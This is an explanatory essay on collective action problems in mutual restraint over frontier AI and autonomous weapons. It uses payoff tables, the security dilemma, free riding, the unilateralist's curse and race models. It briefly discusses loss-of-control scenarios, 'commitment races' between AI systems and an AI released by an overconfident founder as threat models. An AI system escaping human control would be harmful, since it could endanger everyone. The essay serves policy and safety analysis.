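# Collective action problems in mutual restraint on frontier AI and autonomous weapons

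## Restraint between rivals and the games used to describe it

Mutual restraint means that two or more parties each refrain from developing or using something on the understanding that the others will too. Rivals have tried it with battleships, poison gas and nuclear missiles. Governments, companies and researchers now discuss it for autonomous weapons and the most advanced artificial intelligence. Rivals may all gain if they all hold back, but one that holds back alone may lose badly.

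An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, an operator might launch a drone toward an area, where it picks out and strikes vehicles on its own. Officials deciding whether their state should forgo such weapons may dislike leaving the decision to kill to software, and they may worry that two forces armed with them could start a fight no commander ordered. They also know that a weapon that needs no approval can fire sooner, and can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. If the neighbouring army fields such weapons and theirs does not, their own soldiers may suffer as a result.

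A government might consider pausing the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause would give researchers time to improve the imperfect methods for controlling and testing these systems. But a rival might keep training and gain a lead in cyber operations, weapons design or economic output that the government could never win back.

The right decision in both cases depends on what somebody else does, and that somebody faces the same question.

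### The payoff table

Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game has players (the parties who choose), strategies (the options open to each) and payoffs (how much each player values each possible outcome, counting its safety and conscience as well as its advantage over the rival). In the simplest version, two players each choose to restrain or race, where racing covers building, deploying or training without limits. The table shows the payoff of each of the four outcomes to the player choosing the row.

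| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party restrains** | C | S |
| **Party races** | T | R |

So C is what a party gets when both restrain, T when it races alone, R when both race, and S when it restrains alone. (Many textbooks use R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation and P for the "punishment" of mutual defection. Here R always means that both race.)

The usual way to predict the outcome is to look for a Nash equilibrium. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the non-profit Effective Altruism Foundation, defines this as a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Finding the equilibria of this table takes two comparisons. Comparing C with T gives a player's best reply to a rival that restrains, and comparing R with S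 gives its best reply to a rival that races.

Officials reasoned this way well before game theory existed. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain "a considerable defensive advantage at considerable financial cost" (T). If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage (S). If both built, the advantages would roughly cancel and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would still be much better off than if only Russia had built (R). The memorandum therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, it omits the possibility that neither side would build (C). Without an estimate of that outcome, nobody could tell whether a deal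 with Russia was worth seeking.

### Three orderings of the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's payoffs are ordered T > C > R > S, for example 4, 3, 2 and 1. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Since racing is better either way, both race and each gets 2, though each could have had 3 if both had restrained. This is the standard picture of an arms race, in which both sides arm although both would prefer that neither did.

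Reassurance does not help here, because a party certain of its rival's restraint would race to get T, but enforcement does help. A penalty of 2 on any party that raced while the other restrained would lower T from 4 to 2, below C, so neither party would gain by racing against a restrained rival. Racing would still be the best reply to racing, because R would remain above S. To make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, the penalty would have to fall on every racer, including two that race together. No authority has the power to impose that penalty on states.

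Repetition can partly substitute for an enforcer. Jervis notes that in a single round the only rational response is to defect (to do what the understanding rules out). If the same players keep meeting with no known last round, a party that races today gives up the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. Jervis therefore recommends breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can check what the other has done and loses little if the other cheats. This advice assumes that there will be a next round, so it is much less useful where a single successful defection could settle the contest for good.

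The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, has the ordering C > T > R > S. Jervis takes the story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one hunter runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. The game has two equilibria, because each hunter does best to stay if he expects the others to stay, and to leave if he expects them to leave. The hunt can therefore fail even though no hunter wants to exploit the others.

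Cooperation in a stag hunt can fail because one hunter suspects that another does not understand the situation or cannot resist chasing a rabbit. Voicing the suspicion makes failure more likely, because it gives the others reason to think the speaker is about to leave. Jervis observes that even a hunter who trusts his companions and prefers venison is likely to go for the rabbit if he will starve without eating today. States face a further difficulty because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

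Restraint in an assurance game is easier when inspection, open conduct or other reassurance gives each side grounds to expect restraint from the other. Making S less terrible also helps, because the level of trust a party needs depends on how much it would lose if cheated. A state that could absorb that loss can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to guess. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, much of which was about the size of S. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

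Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. The ordering is T > C > S > R. The worst outcome is for both to race, so a party that is sure its rival will race does better to yield. In two of the equilibria, one side races and the other yields, and each side prefers the one in which it races. In a third, both choose at random. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order just given, each side races half the time, and both race one time in four. If the payoff when both race is −7 instead of 1, each races one time in ten, and both race one time in a hundred. In this third equilibrium, making the worst outcome worse leads both sides to race less often, but the chance that both race never reaches zero.

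The characteristic move in chicken is to commit to not swerving. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no choice but to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda raises the possibility of such "commitment races" between AI systems or the people overseeing them. Transparency may let a country catch its rival preparing a dangerous commitment in time to object, but it can also help the commitment work, because the other side has to see it. To avoid a collision, the players need a channel for talking, time to back down, or an accepted rule about who gives way, such as a traffic light provides at a crossing.

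Jervis concludes that cooperation becomes more likely as C and S rise, as T and R fall, and as each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. Lowering R by making an all-out race more damaging strengthens the case for restraint, but once R drops below S the game becomes chicken, in which a reckless party can use the shared fear of disaster to force the other to yield.

In another possible ordering, C beats T and S beats R. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, describe the American decisions to give up chemical and biological weapons in nearly these terms, saying that the United States concluded that keeping them would not add to its security even if other states still had them. States can easily renounce a technology that is of little use to them. Autonomous weapons and frontier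 AI are hard cases because many officials believe they are very useful, and it is disputed which of the three harder orderings applies to them.

### The security dilemma

The payoffs in the table are assumptions, and they do not explain why a government that wants only to be left alone so often faces a rival that races. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic explanation. Where groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each must worry about attack, so each acquires power to protect itself. That power makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz called this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no group intends to attack.

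Jervis illustrates the security dilemma with the Royal Navy. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet big enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also blockade other countries and cut off their colonies. British leaders could sincerely say they wished Japan or Germany no harm, but this did little to reassure other governments, which were alarmed by what the ships could do.

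In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. A rough test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Where attack has the advantage, states expect wars to be short and profitable, and waiting for clear evidence that a neighbour is arming is too dangerous. Where defence has the advantage, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. Beliefs can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 European leaders were convinced that the attacker would win quickly, so they armed, recruited allies in advance and felt pressure to strike first, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage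 in the war that followed.

The other condition is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If states can protect themselves with defences that cannot be used to invade a neighbour, such as a line of forts, those with peaceful aims can recognise one another, and a state that starts to buy offensive arms gives warning of its plans.

Jervis combines the two conditions into four worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, so peaceful states have to arm as aggressors do. He thinks most of history belongs to a milder world, in which the weapons still look alike but defence is stronger. States of roughly equal power can often all be fairly secure there. If attack has the advantage but the weapons differ, aggression remains possible, though watchful neighbours will have warning of it. In the safest world, defence is stronger and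 anyone can tell the weapons apart.

Critics have long doubted that offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advancing troops. Nuclear weapons even reverse the usual labels. Protecting a country's cities can look threatening, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. Jervis still maintains that some cases are clear, and that weapons can often be judged more or less offensive even when they can't be classified absolutely.

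The two technologies look unpromising on this second condition. A drone swarm that guards an air base can usually attack another country's base too. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair it and those who break into it, and a data centre full of chips reveals little about the purpose of the model being trained there. It is much harder to judge whether the two technologies favour attack or defence overall.

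Seeing the security dilemma everywhere is also dangerous, because some states really are aggressive. British leaders of the 1930s, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, assumed that Hitler's grievances were limited and that a fairer settlement would satisfy him. Jervis judges that this policy, which would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, helped to destroy Europe.

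### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

For much of the 1950s, people working on disarmament had little to do with military strategists. Disarmament seemed either to require friendlier relations between the superpowers or to promise them. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, rejected that division in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined the essential feature of arms control as the recognition of a common interest, and of the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments" (quoted in Jervis, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). Schelling had already argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first printed in 1960) that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy.

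In an assurance game, two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war if striking first brings a large advantage, each attacking because it expects the other to. Both are then safer if neither side's forces are vulnerable to a first strike. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a government that can survive an attack has less reason to launch one in a panic.

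Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Having fewer weapons might or might not serve those aims. As Larsen and Wirtz explain, states could even agree to increase some kinds of armament if that made a crisis less dangerous, and some advocates of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. States can also practise arms control without a treaty, through unilateral steps or unspoken understandings.

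Larsen and Wirtz call restraint between rivals "a high-stakes gamble" in which a government stakes national survival on little more than trust and the expectation that the other side will hold back too. Governments have accepted the gamble because arming without limit against a rival doing the same is also dangerous.

Jervis adds the harder objection that the theory fits wars that begin in fear better than wars that begin in ambition. A state facing a determined aggressor may be right to want the enemy's forces vulnerable, so a policy that makes military sense may be bad for arms control. He still thinks bitter enemies have some room to cooperate, and cites the restraint on poison gas during the Second World War, though he grants that one side or the other may have held back only because it misjudged its own interests.

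## Free riding and exposure: what a lone defector does to the others

When one party drops out of a common effort, the others may lose a little or nearly everything. Economists call the milder case free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit that others provide without contributing to it. The rivalry over AI is partly free riding, and many writers describe it that way, but a state that holds back while its rival races may suffer much worse than an unfair share of the burden.

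### A public good with one free rider

Suppose ten parties can each contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Each contribution takes 1 unit from its giver and gives 0.3 units to each of the ten, including the giver. If all contribute, each receives 3 units and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If one does not, it receives 2.7 units from the others' contributions and gives up nothing, while each of the other nine has a net gain of 1.7.

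Each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.3 to the party that made it. If all ten follow that reasoning, they all end with 0. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one. A lone free rider lowers each of the others' payoffs by only 0.3, and the public good is still provided. Even if six parties gave nothing, the remaining four would each end with 0.2, which is still better than having no public good. However many others drop out, contributing leaves a party only 0.7 worse off than not contributing.

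Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave groups of students these same returns, mostly for course credit. Each student had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. A token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or 0.3 cents to every member of the group if the student gave it up. Standard theory predicts that nobody gives anything. Many students gave, and groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10, perhaps partly because a gift did more total good in a large group. By the last round in groups of 100, 35% to 40% of students gave nothing, but 15% to 20% still gave all their tokens, so a public good can keep some support even when a third of its beneficiaries contribute nothing.

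### How much trust restraint requires

Now suppose the ten parties are states that have all given up a weapon, and one secretly builds it. If the weapon is powerful enough, the other nine, unlike the nine contributors, do not keep most of the benefit. Jervis observes that where no authority can enforce agreements, cooperation that rewards everyone when others reciprocate "may bring disaster if they do not".

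A restrained party's exposure, R − S, is how much worse off it is when a rival defects than if it had raced as well. In the public good example, a party that contributes alone gets −0.7 instead of 0, so its exposure is 0.7. For a disarmed state, exposure may include the loss of its independence.

Exposure determines how much trust a party needs before restraint makes sense. Take two parties in an assurance game, where each would rather restrain if the other does, and let *p* be one party's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain. Its expected payoffs, meaning the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, are:

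- if it restrains, *p*C + (1 − *p*)S
- if it races, *p*T + (1 − *p*)R

Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p*(C − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(R − S). The left side is the advantage of restraint with a restrained rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is exposure, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

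With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so a party should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to restrain as to race. If S falls to −20 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 22/23, or about 0.96. At S = −97 it is 0.99. Both parties still like mutual restraint best, but when S is −20, a party that is 90% sure its rival will restrain will race anyway. C would have to rise from 4 to 25 to bring the threshold back to 1/2 by making mutual restraint more attractive.

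Even a government that is sure of its rival's good intentions cannot be sure that the rival will restrain itself. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which trust is the probability that the other side is benign, meaning that it has the preferences of an assurance game. A hostile side has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and defects in a single round whatever it believes. A benign side may also defect, out of fear. So *p*, the chance that the rival restrains itself, is the chance that it is benign multiplied by the chance that a benign rival restrains itself despite that fear. If the threshold for *p* is 0.96 and a government is 97% sure that its rival is benign, it must also be about 99% sure that a benign rival will restrain itself.

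In a prisoner's dilemma, racing beats restraint however likely the other side is to show restraint. If the other side holds back, which it does with probability *p*, racing yields T and restraint yields the smaller payoff C. If the other side races, racing yields R and restraint yields the smaller payoff S. The expected advantage of racing over restraint is therefore *p*(T − C) + (1 − *p*)(R − S), which is positive for every *p* from 0 to 1.

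Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and he contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions and still stop it. Austria was more exposed. It had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' domestic affairs, which made it a threat to others.

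Insurance against the worst outcome can therefore sustain cooperation. Jervis's example is a plan to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. Suppose each was willing to stay if most others stayed, but in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the least for their homes. The guarantee would make people more likely to stay because it would raise the payoff for leaving last. However, a state that becomes safe by growing stronger than all the others can exploit them, which raises their exposure. Jervis's ideal is a state that can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation collapsed.

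### Defeat and shared disaster

A lone defector can defeat the parties that held back, or cause a disaster that harms everyone, itself included. An army that secretly builds autonomous weapons might use them to win a war. A company that secretly trains a very capable AI system might lose control of it, endangering the company's own country as much as any other. A single project could lead to either outcome, and its managers may not know which until late.

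In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a model of two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. A state can win safely, lose safely, or share in a catastrophe. They call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival, and they allow it to exceed the whole value of winning.

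A simple calculation shows how the risk of a shared disaster changes a defector's incentives. Suppose each side values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0, mutual restraint at 0.5 and a disaster at −5. A lone racer wins unless it causes a disaster. With no risk of disaster, its expected payoff, T, is 1, so it does better to defect. If the chance of disaster is 15%, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use for a state that races, T falls to 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. That is less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint, so the would-be defector does better to comply, even if nobody could punish it for defecting.

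Restraint does not protect a party from a disaster caused by a rival that races. If the chance of disaster is 15% whether one side races or both, the disaster lowers R, the payoff to each of two racers, and S, the payoff to a lone restrainer, by similar amounts. With equally matched sides, R is −0.325 and S is −0.75. This is an assurance game in which restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 52% likely to restrain too, so fear of the rival can still cause a race. If instead each racer adds its own independent 15% chance, two racers together bring a 28% chance of disaster, and R falls to about −1.03. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether having one fewer racer noticeably lowers the chance of disaster, which is a question about technology more than diplomacy.

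If further racing increases the danger, that may also help restrain rivals over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to a full race. The prospect of racing each other later can give both a reason to go slowly now, even if no one enforces restraint.

A party may defect anyway because it estimates the risk differently. In the calculation above, racing alone beats mutual restraint whenever the chance of disaster is below about 8%. A government that accepts the 15% figure would hold back, while one that puts the chance at 5% would expect 0.70 from racing and go ahead. Experts disagree about whether the risk exceeds a threshold like this. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI.

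A state may also defect because it is losing. If it expects to come second under any peaceful arrangement, mutual restraint may be worth much less than 0.5 to it. In one region of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe and the weaker state races, because the leader's caution gives it a small chance to overtake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips with built-in controls might support agreements, treats defection as a choice that weighs a better chance of winning against a higher chance of catastrophe, and warns that somebody might accept the gamble. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests why leaders might weigh the two badly. Defeat by a rival can look certain and immediate, while an AI catastrophe can look only probable and distant.

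### Defection by mistake

A lone defector need not be selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which affects everyone.

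In their model, several agents can each take an action that affects all of them. Every agent wants only the common good and independently estimates the action's value, with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent then wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. The chance rises even though each agent's judgment is no worse, because whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic agent, whose estimate is nearly always too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

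Applied to restraint, the argument implies that a lone defector will often be the party that most underestimates the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such a person, an idealistic founder who believes he has solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values, dismisses the few outsiders who can see what he is doing, and releases the AI. A fine would not deter him, because he expects to save the world. The more founders like him there are, the more likely a catastrophic error becomes.

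Bostrom and colleagues propose other remedies. Agents can pool their evidence before deciding, or correct for the curse privately by asking what the action is probably worth if everybody else has judged it harmful. When true values cluster around zero with the same spread as the errors, an agent in a group of four should act only if its own estimate exceeds 1. Agents can also keep their opinions but leave the decision to a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, stresses that the curse afflicts agents who fail to allow for it and is not a flaw in collective action as such.

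The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When an arrangement needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead. A treaty that enters into force only after every signatory ratifies it can therefore fail because one government underestimates its value. A unanimity rule thus protects existing restraint but makes new agreements harder to reach.

Many people doubt that conformity is a good rule. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is more favourable to acting alone, and observes that people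 tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. This warning is fair for everyday disputes but less persuasive where one mistake could cause an irreversible disaster, because the gains from a hundred successful mavericks may not make up for it.

### Total effort, best effort, weakest link and restraint

The public good with ten contributors depends on their total contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods depend on the smallest contribution and others on the largest. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett extended the idea to goods that states supply to the whole world and gave mutual restraint its own category.

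| Kind of good | What the supply depends on | Example | If one party does not do its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The combined effort of all | Limiting climate change | The supply falls by that party's share |
| Single best effort | The largest effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Nothing changes if another party acts |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Everyone's effort may fail |
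| Mutual restraint | Parties not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | The harm depends on the others' exposure |

(Barrett's fifth category, coordination, covers common standards such as those for measuring time, which largely enforce themselves.)

Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, uses small countries to illustrate the difference. The world can limit climate change without Monaco, whose emissions hardly matter, but it cannot eradicate polio while any country still has the virus.

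Hirshleifer found that parties come closer to the ideal supply of a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution, than of a good that depends on total effort. They fall furthest short when the good depends on the single best effort. A party that lowers the minimum spoils a weakest-link good for itself too, so it cannot free-ride on the others. When only the best effort counts, each party can hope that another will make it. Experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern.

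Restraint resembles a weakest-link good, such as polio eradication, in that one failure can undo it. But restraint is harder to supply, because a country that secretly arms may gain a good deal of power over its disarmed neighbours, while one that neglects its polio vaccinations gains none over its vaccinated neighbours. If racing offered no advantage and brought only a shared disaster, restraint would be much more like eradicating polio. Barrett's category is broad enough to include bans on nuclear tests and on some biotechnology research, where one violation need not ruin the states that comply. In all these cases, according to the version of his table in AI Impacts (2016), states have to agree on what not to do, nobody has to share out any costs, and enforcement is difficult.

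AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, uses the table to separate two parts of making superintelligence safe. It classes the technical work as a single best effort, because one country could do it for everyone, and not seizing the benefits for one's own side as mutual restraint. The first classification is conditional, since a country in a race may neglect the technical work even when it would benefit.

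The number of parties matters far more to restraint than to a shared fund. Suppose that each of ten parties complies with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. In the public good example, a contributor's expected payoff barely drops, from 2 to about 1.95. But the chance that all ten comply is only about 82% (0.98^10). If a single defector is enough to leave the others with S, and the trust threshold is 0.96, then restraint is just worthwhile for a party facing two rivals that each comply with a probability of 0.98, but not for a party facing three. With nine rivals, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995.

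This arithmetic is too pessimistic for some cases. It should count only parties capable of a dangerous defection, and Roussel and colleagues justify modelling just two on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Many more states could acquire autonomous weapons, but most of those could threaten only their neighbours. Compliance is also not independent, because one government's defection may frighten several others into following.

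### The comparison with climate change

Philosopher Tim Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* responds to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He compares AI to a subway that everybody wants and nobody wants to pay for. He argues that if some companies pause, the rest can carry on and later share the benefits of safer AI. He calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" because neither greenhouse gases nor the dangers of AI stay within the country that produces them. He concludes that voluntary pledges will fail and that governments need rules they can enforce.

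Safety research costs money, and companies that did not pay for it can use the published results. Drafting a common testing standard takes effort, which companies can leave to whoever cares most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds a classic free-rider problem among rational, self-interested AI firms, and notes that an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island could make the public lose trust in the whole industry. One company's precautions therefore protect its competitors' revenue as well as its own. A company that takes more than its share of precautions loses some money, but the precautions still do some good.

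Juvshik also mentions that companies which keep going could get ahead in an AI arms race, but he treats this as part of the same free ride, when it is a different problem. A country that keeps burning coal while others cut back enjoys the cooler climate their cuts produce, and perhaps cheaper steel, but it does not gain the ability to disable their defences. The others' cuts still slow the warming, and they can expect to have years to negotiate with the offender. A state whose rival has secretly built a decisive weapon may not have time to negotiate.

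Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two pressures separately in a model of three AI companies. One is free riding, since each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. The other is the contest for a commercial prize that goes disproportionately to whoever arrives first. When the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months; under a common rule they would take 69. The contest's share of the resulting difference in the chance of catastrophe depends on which pressure Gan removes first. The average over both orders is 65% if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Free riding accounts for the rest, which is more than half in the second case. The split is illustrative, since Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the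 model reproduces an assumed racing speed. The model also considers only a commercial prize, and a state that loses a war is more exposed than a company that loses a market.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries and brings out the difference more sharply. When both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by both, with safety research continuing, cuts it to 27%. The same pause by the leading country alone cuts it to 29%, which is nearly as good. As a contribution to the world's safety, then, the leader's pause hardly needs the follower to join in. But after 12 months a leader that pauses alone lets the follower overtake it, so it cannot safely go on, whereas two countries pausing together can. (These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country gets through the risky period. If the follower must still get through its own, even a two-year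 joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.)

The remedies differ as well. Anomaly, following Barrett, credits the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with solving both the free-rider problem and the assurance problem. Once enough countries had signed, its trade sanctions made staying outside expensive, and each member could expect the others to stay in. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 wealthy countries and solved neither problem. Anomaly adds that Montreal had an easier task because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it restricted. Such sanctions could work on a company that skimps on safety testing, or on a state that wants a modest advantage and will need its trading partners next year. They offer less protection against a state that expects its breakout to succeed before sanctions take effect.

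## Models of AI and weapons races: which game are the rivals in?

The threat of sanctions can hold back a state in a prisoner's dilemma, while two states in an assurance game may need only good evidence of each other's restraint. The right remedy therefore depends on which game the rivals are in. Most people who model AI races agree that a party usually does worse by holding back while its rival races than by racing too, so R is greater than S. They disagree mainly over whether racing against a restrained rival is better than mutual restraint, that is, whether T is greater than C.

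### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is capability minus safety level. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If it is 0.7, the winner's AI works as intended with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

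A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and one team is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would make its victory worthless. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The other team would have to set its own level below 0.3 to overtake, and it does just as well by letting a fairly careful rival win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions at all, although each would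 have had an even chance of a safe win if both had been fully careful.

Knowledge of capabilities thus creates some of the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when µ is 2, meaning the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by cutting safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
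| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has a one in *n* chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance a little, whatever the number of teams, but the added danger matters only if that team wins. A team wins half the time when there are two teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, so it has less reason to be careful when there are more teams. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more if it is weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader also cuts safety when a rival is close behind, for fear of losing.

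The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

Enmity in this model also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it is the loss from a rival's success divided by the difference in value between victory and disaster. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −5, enmity is only 1/6, however much the two sides dislike each other. For two teams with full information, the risk in the table would then be 8% instead of 42%. Convincing rivals that a disaster would be terrible can therefore reduce the risk as much as making them friends.

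### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. The decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

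More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to cut safety if doing so barely changes its chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible. The United States poured money into the project, and it later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. (His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely.)

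Decisiveness also determines whether states should know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners, but one that learns it is level with its rival may cut more. Openness helps in a race where luck matters a lot, because the first effect is stronger, but it can make things worse in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at *m* = 6.

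They match the model to four historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Credible information about Soviet weakness might have slowed the American build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, started a race in space by showing publicly that the two countries were close. South Africa avoided a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret. Argentina and Brazil, which knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, saw little point in racing.

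The cases make the mechanism plausible but are weak evidence for it. The model is about the danger of an accident with a new technology, while the main danger of the missile build-up was war. Argentina and Brazil also had other reasons to stay out, including the benefits of peaceful nuclear cooperation.

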